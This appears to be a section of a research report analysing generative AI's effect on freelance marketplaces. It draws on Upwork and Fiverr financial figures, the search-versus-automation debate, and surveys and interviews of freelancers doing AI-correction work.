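Upwork attributes the rise in spending per client to "increased engagement with existing clients" and a shift towards higher-value work. But the average also rises when small clients leave. Suppose 50 clients each spend $500 a year and another 50 each spend $9,500, for an average of $5,000. If ten of the small clients leave, the average rises to $5,500, even though no client spends more.

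Losing low-spending clients could by itself account for the increase in Upwork's average spending per client. In the year to September 2026, the marketplace had about 77,000 fewer active clients than in the year before, and total spending fell by about $114 million. If nothing else had changed, the missing clients would have spent around $1,480 each, less than a third of the earlier average of $5,036.

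Some clients are probably also spending more, since contracts worth $100,000 or more rose by 7%. But small clients are the most likely to buy the simple jobs that AI can do, and Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said in August that "lower-complexity work continues to shift toward automation".

Contracts have also grown larger. GSV per contract rose 9% to a record in the third quarter. If Upwork calculated this from the quarter's total GSV, the number of contracts that clients spent money on fell by about 18%. In the second quarter, the average hourly contract reached 100 hours, also a record, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*.

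Contracts are getting larger across the marketplace, including in work unrelated to AI. Losing small jobs would have this effect, and it may also be one reason AI-related projects have larger budgets than others.

### From shares to numbers of postings

An 18% fall in contracts would be close to the 19.1% fall in postings that Huxiu reported for the first half of 2026, although the periods differ. Upwork's quarterly results don't include a count of postings. Outside counts can leave out jobs shown only to invited freelancers, and can drop because Upwork removes more spam. The contract figures make a large fall in postings more believable, because spam postings don't lead to paid contracts.

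If total postings fall by 19%, a subcategory whose share rises from 8% to 9% still has about 9% fewer postings. To keep the same number, any subcategory's share would have to grow by about 23%, which in this case means rising to 9.9%. Of the 12 kinds of work in the earlier table comparing ChatGPT with Upwork, only corporate and contract law had share growth above 23%. Software testing's share grew by 7%, but if Huxiu's figure is right, it had about 13% fewer postings.

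Spending fell much less than postings in the first half of 2026, with GSV down only 1.9%. This can happen because much of the spending can come from existing contracts. A client who has paid a developer $3,000 a month since 2024 adds $18,000 to GSV every half-year without posting anything. When clients post fewer new jobs, spending falls gradually as old contracts end. The steeper fall in the third quarter fits that delay, though clients who stopped hiring that summer could also have caused it.

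The shares that Chin and colleagues published end in June 2026, so they don't include this steeper fall. Upwork announced its third-quarter results on 2 November, eight days before the study came out.

### How much work AI has added

Upwork reported that GSV from "AI-skilled talent" grew by 55% to $112 million in the third quarter, or about 12% of the total. This implies about $72 million a year earlier. The table shows the implied figures for the rest of the marketplace.

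| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-skilled talent | $72 million | $112 million | +$40 million (+55%) |
| All other GSV | $948 million | $802 million | −$146 million (−15%) |
| Total | $1,020 million | $914 million | −$106 million (−10%) |

AI-skilled freelancers brought in about 27 cents more for every dollar of other spending that disappeared. On these figures, the growth of AI work is much too small to make up for the losses elsewhere.

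Even the 27 cents may be too high. "AI-skilled talent" refers to people, whereas Upwork's second-quarter results reported 22% growth in "AI-related work". If the new measure counts everything such people earn, a web developer who adds an AI skill to her profile could move all her income into the AI row without changing what she does. A change in what Upwork counted seems more likely than a real recovery to explain much of the jump from 22% to 55% within three months. A recovery is possible, since Quartr puts growth in AI-related GSV at 53% in the third quarter of 2025.

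The 12% can also be compared with the study's figures. Roughly 12% of postings with several tasks are AI-related. Before any adjustment, the average budget of these AI-related postings is about 70% higher than that of the others. If clients filled both kinds equally often and paid what they offered, AI-related work would make up about 19% of spending on new jobs.

The actual figure is lower, possibly because AI-related postings lead to a hire less often or because clients pay less than they offered. Another reason is that GSV includes many contracts that began before clients asked for AI.

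### Forecasts that turned out too high

At an investor event in 2025, Upwork (2025) predicted that GSV would grow by 4–6% in 2026 and revenue by 6–8%. In August 2026, the company lowered its revenue forecast for the year from about $775 million to $740 million, as StockStory's *UPWK Q2 Deep Dive* (2026) reported. First-half revenue was $387 million, so the cut reduced the implied forecast for the second half by about 9%.

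Automation was part of the reason. Upwork had identified about 10% of its GSV as more exposed to automation, and that work was shrinking faster than the company had expected, according to PYMNTS.

Upwork's third-quarter revenue was slightly above the top of its lowered forecast. But the company expects about $173 million in the fourth quarter, 12.8% less than a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Upwork’s (NASDAQ:UPWK) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 14.7%* (2026). That would bring the year's total to about $746 million, roughly 5% below 2025.

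Upwork expected growth even though it can see every posting, hire and payment on its own marketplace, so its other forecasts about AI and freelance work deserve some caution. These include its earlier view that substitution would be limited and transitional.

GSV may also become a worse measure of freelance work. Upwork is buying WorkMotion, a company that acts as the legal employer of other firms' staff in many countries. If Upwork counts spending on those employees in GSV, the total could rise even if clients spend less on freelancers.

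### Fiverr's larger losses

Fiverr's customers tend to buy much smaller jobs. Its average buyer spent $373 in the year to September 2026, about a fourteenth of what the average Upwork client spent.

Edgeman (2026) reported in *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* that Fiverr had 2.4 million active buyers in that year, 25.8% fewer than the year before. Spending per buyer rose by 12.9%. Multiplying buyers by spending per buyer gives about $895 million in purchases, a fall of 16%. The equivalent fall on Upwork was about 3%.

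Most of the buyers Fiverr has lost left recently. The company still had 3.1 million buyers at the end of 2025, according to Fiverr (2026), so it lost about 700,000 in nine months. At the end of 2025, it expected its 2026 revenue to fall by 3% to 12%. It lowered that forecast in July, and Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) linked the cut to AI.

Fiverr's total revenue understates the decline in its freelance business. Total revenue fell by 15.8% in the third quarter, but marketplace revenue fell by 24.7%. The difference comes from Fiverr's services business, which grew by 3.4% and includes software for running online shops.

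Programming and design projects worth at least $1,000 grew by around 15% over the year. Projects of that size made up 16% of the value of completed work, up from 15% in the previous quarter, but that is still too small a share to offset the decline in cheaper jobs.

Upwork and Fiverr both shrank, so clients moving from one to the other can't explain both declines. The missing clients may have gone to smaller marketplaces, hired freelancers directly or taken on employees. The accounts of two companies can't show the total amount of freelance work, and they leave out freelancers who find clients through friends or former employers.

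### Automation or Google Search?

In August, Upwork's management said automation and changes in Google Search had both reduced the number of active clients, according to StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). Fiverr's chief executive, Micha Kaufman, called the change in search a fundamental upheaval, according to PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026).

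A shop owner who wanted a logo used to type "hire a logo designer" into Google and click on a link to Fiverr. Now she may ask an AI assistant, which may not send her to a marketplace. Fiverr loses a customer whether she then hires a designer elsewhere or has AI make the logo, but a designer gets paid only in the first case.

The two causes also overlap. The owner might ask ChatGPT where to find a designer and then accept its offer to draw the logo. Fiverr would lose a visitor because of the change in search and a sale because of automation, so attributing the loss to only one cause would be arbitrary.

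Some of the figures suggest that automation of the simplest work can't be the whole explanation. Upwork considered a tenth of its GSV more exposed to automation, which amounted to about $97 million in the second quarter. Total GSV fell by $52 million between the second and third quarters, although it had risen slightly between the same quarters of 2025. For automation of the exposed work to explain the whole fall, more than half of that work would have had to disappear in three months. Either automation had spread well beyond the work Upwork considered exposed, or something else, such as search, was causing much of the loss.

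Growth in Fiverr's larger projects slowed in the third quarter, and management blamed search traffic, according to Edgeman. AI is less likely to have replaced a $5,000 app than a $20 caption, so a problem that affects both large and small projects seems more likely to be a loss of visitors than replacement by AI. But AI agents improved quickly during 2026, and success rates in the Remote Labor Index were no lower for longer projects, so automation could have begun to affect larger jobs too.

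The decline in writing is harder to blame on search. If fewer visitors reduced every kind of posting by the same percentage, each kind's share would stay the same, but content writing has lost most of its share since early 2023. The decline also began around ChatGPT's launch, when traffic to the marketplace that Teutloff and colleagues studied was steady. Search therefore explains the losses of 2026 better than those of 2023.

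Both companies have a reason to emphasise search, because investors would find a search problem more reassuring than hearing that customers no longer need the product. Kaufman told investors that Fiverr's difficulty is "not a talent problem" but "a funnel problem, and funnels can be rebuilt". The search explanation may still be true, but neither company has published the figures that would best test it.

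Separate numbers for new and returning clients would be the most useful for distinguishing the effect of search from that of automation. Someone who has hired on Upwork five times doesn't need Google to find it again, so a change in search should mainly reduce the number of new clients. Automation should also reduce how often existing clients come back. Suppose Upwork had 100 new clients and 100 returning ones last year. If it now has 70 new and 98 returning, search is the more likely cause. If it has 85 new and 83 returning, automation probably matters more.

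Upwork's higher spending per client doesn't answer the question, because the average combines both groups and leaves out anyone who has stopped hiring altogether.

Clients now also reach both marketplaces through AI assistants. On Fiverr, first-time buyers who arrived this way spent about 64% more in the third quarter than in the second. On Upwork, spending on work that began through the connection for AI tools it launched in August more than doubled between September and October. Such growth rates are easy to reach from a low starting point, and without dollar amounts, the rates don't show how much of the lost search traffic the new channels replace.

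### What business payment records could add

Businesses' spending records could separate AI's effect on freelance work from other causes better than the marketplaces' accounts do. A corporate-card company such as Ramp can see what a firm pays to both freelance marketplaces and AI companies, so researchers can check whether the firms that spent the most on AI also cut their freelance spending the most.

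This would be another difference-in-differences analysis, with firms that bought little AI as the comparison group. If it included only firms that used freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT, the search for freelancers should matter little, because all of these firms knew where to find them.

But a firm that buys a lot of AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect its hiring. A start-up might use freelancers in its first year, then raise money, hire its own staff and buy AI subscriptions for them. Its freelance spending would fall as its AI spending rose, even if the new staff took over all the freelancers' work.

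Card records also miss some AI use and some freelance work. If an employee writes product descriptions with a free ChatGPT account, the firm would seem not to use AI. If a firm finds a good designer on Upwork and later pays her by bank transfer, it would seem to have stopped using freelancers. The first error would make AI's effect look smaller, while the second could make it look larger or smaller, depending on whether firms that buy a lot of AI are more likely than others to pay their freelancers directly.

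If a firm replaces a $500 freelance article with a $20 AI subscription, its freelance spending falls by $500 while its AI spending rises by only $20. Comparing the two changes in dollars can therefore make substitution look minor, even if every lost job went to AI. Researchers would learn more by following individual firms and checking what each one stopped buying after its first AI purchase.

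## What freelancers and clients say

Marketplace and payment records show what clients asked for and spent, but not how freelancers used their hours. In surveys and interviews, freelancers describe clients who bring them work half made by AI and want a person to fix it, often for less than they used to pay for original work. That could explain some of the extra time on AI-related contracts. But most of these accounts come from small groups of volunteers, so they can't be used to measure how common this is.

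### More skilled Americans say they freelance

For its *Future Workforce Index 2026*, Upwork surveyed 2,400 skilled American workers in March and April 2026. To count as skilled, people had to work above the administrative level and earn more than a minimum based on government salary data. Upwork found that 38% of these workers freelanced, up from 28% a year earlier. Among full-time employees, 58% said they were considering freelancing, up from 36%.

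Chance alone can't explain the ten-point rise if both surveys sampled the same population at random. The previous year's survey, which Upwork's *The Freedom Premium* describes, covered 3,000 people, so the margin of error on the increase is about 2.5 points. But a different pay threshold or way of finding respondents could also change the result. Upwork didn't say in its announcement how much freelancing someone must do to count as a freelancer, so an accountant with one weekend client might count the same as someone who freelances full time.

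More freelancers wouldn't necessarily mean more freelance work. If the share of workers who freelance rose from 28% to 38% and the total amount of freelance work stayed the same, each freelancer would have about a quarter less work. Upwork thinks people want more control over their careers, but people who had lost a job, or feared losing one, might give the same answers. Upwork also makes money when people freelance, so it would help to see the exact questions before relying on the results.

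Brett and Liu combined the survey with Upwork's marketplace data. The index's best-known claim, that whether AI work gains or loses value "comes down to judgment", is based on the marketplace data. Upwork inferred the importance of judgment from higher earnings in work that a language model had classified as more complex. It didn't measure judgment or ask the survey's respondents about it.

One of its examples is AI-augmented professional services, which grew 72% in volume while earnings rose 22%. The example fits the claim if 22% is the rise in earnings per contract, but if it is the rise in total earnings, the average contract paid about 29% less. The first reading is more likely because Upwork presents the figure as good news. Even then, longer contracts could have raised earnings without clients paying more for judgment.

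### Using AI while competing with it

Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Hasan found them through personal contacts, referrals and Facebook groups. All had completed at least three paid projects, earned more than $300, and kept an active profile on a site such as Upwork or Fiverr. Most were young, and 25 were students.

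Twenty-one of the 30 used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Eleven of the 16 thought it was replacing other people, such as beginners, people who do basic tasks, or people in another field. One web developer said it was hurting graphic design and writing but that demand for web work was strong.

Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Each has a reason to use AI to keep up, but when competitors and clients use it too, the work looks easier and its price falls. Clients can bargain the price down without proving that they could do the work with AI. One woman who does online marketing said that clients sometimes offer less than she asks for a design and tell her, "I can do this with AI, too."

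A former graphic designer said that freelancers he knew once had an unwritten rule against charging less than $5 for a logo, but people now charge $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva.

Freelancers can charge less per job and still earn more per hour. If a $5 logo used to take two hours and a $2 logo now takes 15 minutes with AI, the designer's pay rises from $2.50 to $8 an hour. But she needs two and a half times as many orders to earn the same total, and other designers with the same tools are competing for them.

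Only three people described price pressure directly, and nobody said their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Hasan therefore presents the bind as an idea to test, perhaps by tracking the price of the same kind of task over several years. The 1.5% gap in hourly rates on Upwork can't settle the question, because it compares AI-related postings with others from the same month. If AI had lowered rates for both, the gap could still be close to zero.

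### Paid to correct what AI made

In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that freelancers are moving from making things to checking and correcting what AI has made. This is a workshop position paper, not a study with its own results, and it draws on unfinished interview research. Rajpal doesn't say how many people the researchers interviewed or how they chose them. In those interviews, freelancers say that clients do routine work with AI, notice that it looks machine-made, and hire someone to fix it for less than they once paid for original work.

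Rajpal's main example is translation, where this happened before ChatGPT. As machine translation improved, many translators began post-editing, or revising machine drafts. Clients pay less for this than for a translation from scratch because they assume most of the work is done. But a fluent sentence can still be wrong, and finding the error may take more care than writing a new translation.

The Guardian found similar complaints among freelancers in September 2026. According to InternetUA's summary of its report, *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (2026), the illustrator Todd Van Linda turned down an offer of about $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI-made pictures for a children's book. The client expected each picture to take about 15 minutes. At Van Linda's rate of $65 an hour, $500 would pay for roughly half an hour per picture. Another freelancer said that a single picture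 from an AI-made tarot deck could take two or three hours to fix. At that pace, the children's book would take 26 to 45 hours and pay $11 to $19 an hour.

Other freelancers also told The Guardian that clients offer too little for such work, as Southern (2026) reported in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*. A designer called Lisa used to make logos and illustrations but now gets requests to correct AI-generated ones. She has lost 60% to 70% of her annual income and has started refusing these jobs, according to Guillaud (2026) in *Les nettoyeurs de résultats d’IA*.

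Demand for repairs seems to be growing. According to Guardian figures quoted by Guillaud, Freelancer.com postings with terms such as "AI error" rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760. Upwork recorded a 70% rise in AI-related correction jobs over a year. Repairs are probably still a small part of the market. Zhu and colleagues collected 1.8 million Freelancer.com postings over 28 months, and at that rate the site would have about 700,000 in 11 months. Repairs would then be about 1.5% of postings, though a search for terms like "AI error" misses clients who only write "fix these pictures".

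### Are freelancers losing skills?

Rajpal expects this shift to weaken freelancers' skills. They learn mostly through paid work, so a writer who spends the day correcting AI drafts gets less practice at writing. If AI later learns to correct its own drafts, that writer will have lost the old skill without learning a new one. This is plausible, but Rajpal doesn't measure anyone's skills. Correcting drafts can also teach people something, and Rajpal asks whether platforms could design the work so that it does.

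*Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026), which Rajpal co-wrote with Imteyaz, Lopez and others, adds a little more evidence. The researchers surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them. They recruited participants through a job posting on Upwork and accepted only those who had at least a year's experience on a freelance platform and had used generative AI to learn new skills.

When asked how AI had affected their work, 25 of the 71 participants mentioned relying on it too much or losing skills. One said they depended on AI for tasks they "used to do confidently". But 30 said AI helped them learn, and a person could be counted in both groups. The study left out beginners. It also left out people who avoid AI, who might have been more negative.

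Freelancers can feel dependent on AI without having lost any skill. A writer may use it for every first draft and still write well without it. None of these studies tested freelancers without AI and repeated the test a year later, which could show whether those who mostly correct AI's work had fallen behind those who still do their own.

### Whom clients say they trust

Clients in Upwork's own survey trusted people who use AI much more than AI working alone. Upwork surveyed 673 clients in October 2024 and published the results in June 2025. It found that 66% highly trusted work from freelancers using AI tools, while 26% trusted work delivered by AI alone. Clients trusted people using AI about as much as people working without it.

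The survey is old for this subject. Even a year later, agents failed almost every project in the Remote Labor Index, so clients had good reason not to trust AI to work alone. They might answer differently now that agents are much better.

A survey of a marketplace's current clients also leaves out people who have stopped hiring. Suppose 40 of 100 clients trust AI alone, and 20 of them leave because they no longer need freelancers. In a survey of the remaining 80, only 25% would say they trust AI alone.

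Research that Upwork didn't sponsor has similar findings, though it has the same problem with missing clients. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, surveyed 145 clients recruited through freelance platforms. About 78% allowed freelancers to use AI, and 39% wanted them to use it as much as possible. Fewer than 5% (at most seven people) wanted them to automate the work entirely.

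Hwang and colleagues also interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed another 200. Most freelancers (79%) used AI, but only 9% said they would tell clients without being asked, while 26% of clients expected them to. Clients were moderately confident that they could spot AI-assisted work, rating themselves 3.1 out of 5 on average. So some clients who say they trust people working without AI have probably been paying for work done with it, which makes Upwork's comparison between people working with and without AI less meaningful.

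### What the extra hours may consist of

The 41% difference in hours could come from building things, revising AI drafts or checking AI's output. Chin and colleagues don't separate the three. Building would be the most encouraging explanation for freelancers, because the extra hours would be new work.

Two of the freelancers in Hasan's study described revising work that clients had started with AI. A graphic designer said many clients send her AI-generated ideas that she then has to redo. A web developer said clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI and then get stuck.

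A half-built project should normally take fewer hours to finish, so revising AI's work can't by itself explain longer contracts. Suppose an ordinary contract takes 40 hours and an AI-related one takes 56. If AI has already done 65% of the second project and the freelancer does the rest at a normal speed, the whole project would have taken 160 hours without AI. Either clients are attempting much larger projects than before, which is the rebound that Chin and colleagues propose, or repairing AI's work takes far longer than the 65% figure suggests, and clients are paying for AI's mistakes. Upwork's data on hours can't show which is happening.

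Checking AI's output could add time even when the client supplies no AI draft. Ten of the 71 people Imteyaz and colleagues surveyed complained about errors, and one recalled wasting time on answers full of invented information. But 29 said AI made them faster, so it isn't clear that checking makes the average job longer.

The 41% comes only from hourly contracts, so some of the worst-paid repairs wouldn't affect the hours. For example, the client with the children's book offered Van Linda a fixed sum.

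Corrections could also pay poorly even though the gap in posted hourly rates is tiny. If a fifth of AI-related postings were for corrections at 20% below the usual rate, and the rest offered 7% above it, the average would be only 1% to 2% above the usual rate. Upwork could check this by separating jobs in which the client supplies an AI draft from those that start from nothing, and comparing their rates and hours.

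### Who can move into this work

Experienced people seem better placed to take on the harder AI work. The web developer in Hasan's study said that finishing a client's stalled software takes a fairly senior developer, and that AI had replaced junior positions in firms. If AI makes the banners and simple logos that beginners used to sell, beginners may never get the experience they need for harder jobs.

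Freelancers may also need to prove their skills to clients. Imteyaz and colleagues use the term "invisible competencies" for skills that people learn from AI but can't easily prove. Someone who learned from a colleague can name that person, but someone who learned from a private conversation with a chatbot has nothing to show. One freelancer said clients feel more confident when they see a certificate from Google, and others took courses mainly for the certificate. This suggests that the certificates OpenAI and Upwork promote could help freelancers prove their skills, though it doesn't show that they lead to more work or better pay.

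Experience may help people move to new work more than it protects their old work. Hui and colleagues found no sign that strong records protected freelancers in fields exposed to AI after ChatGPT's launch. The designer who described the collapse of logo prices had moved to academic writing because so many basic design jobs had disappeared. But writing is also one of the most exposed fields.

People who gave up freelancing are missing from all these accounts. Hasan required an active profile, while Imteyaz and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues recruited through freelance platforms. Some may have left for better jobs, and others because they ran out of clients. Upwork could contact freelancers who became inactive after 2022 and ask what they do now.
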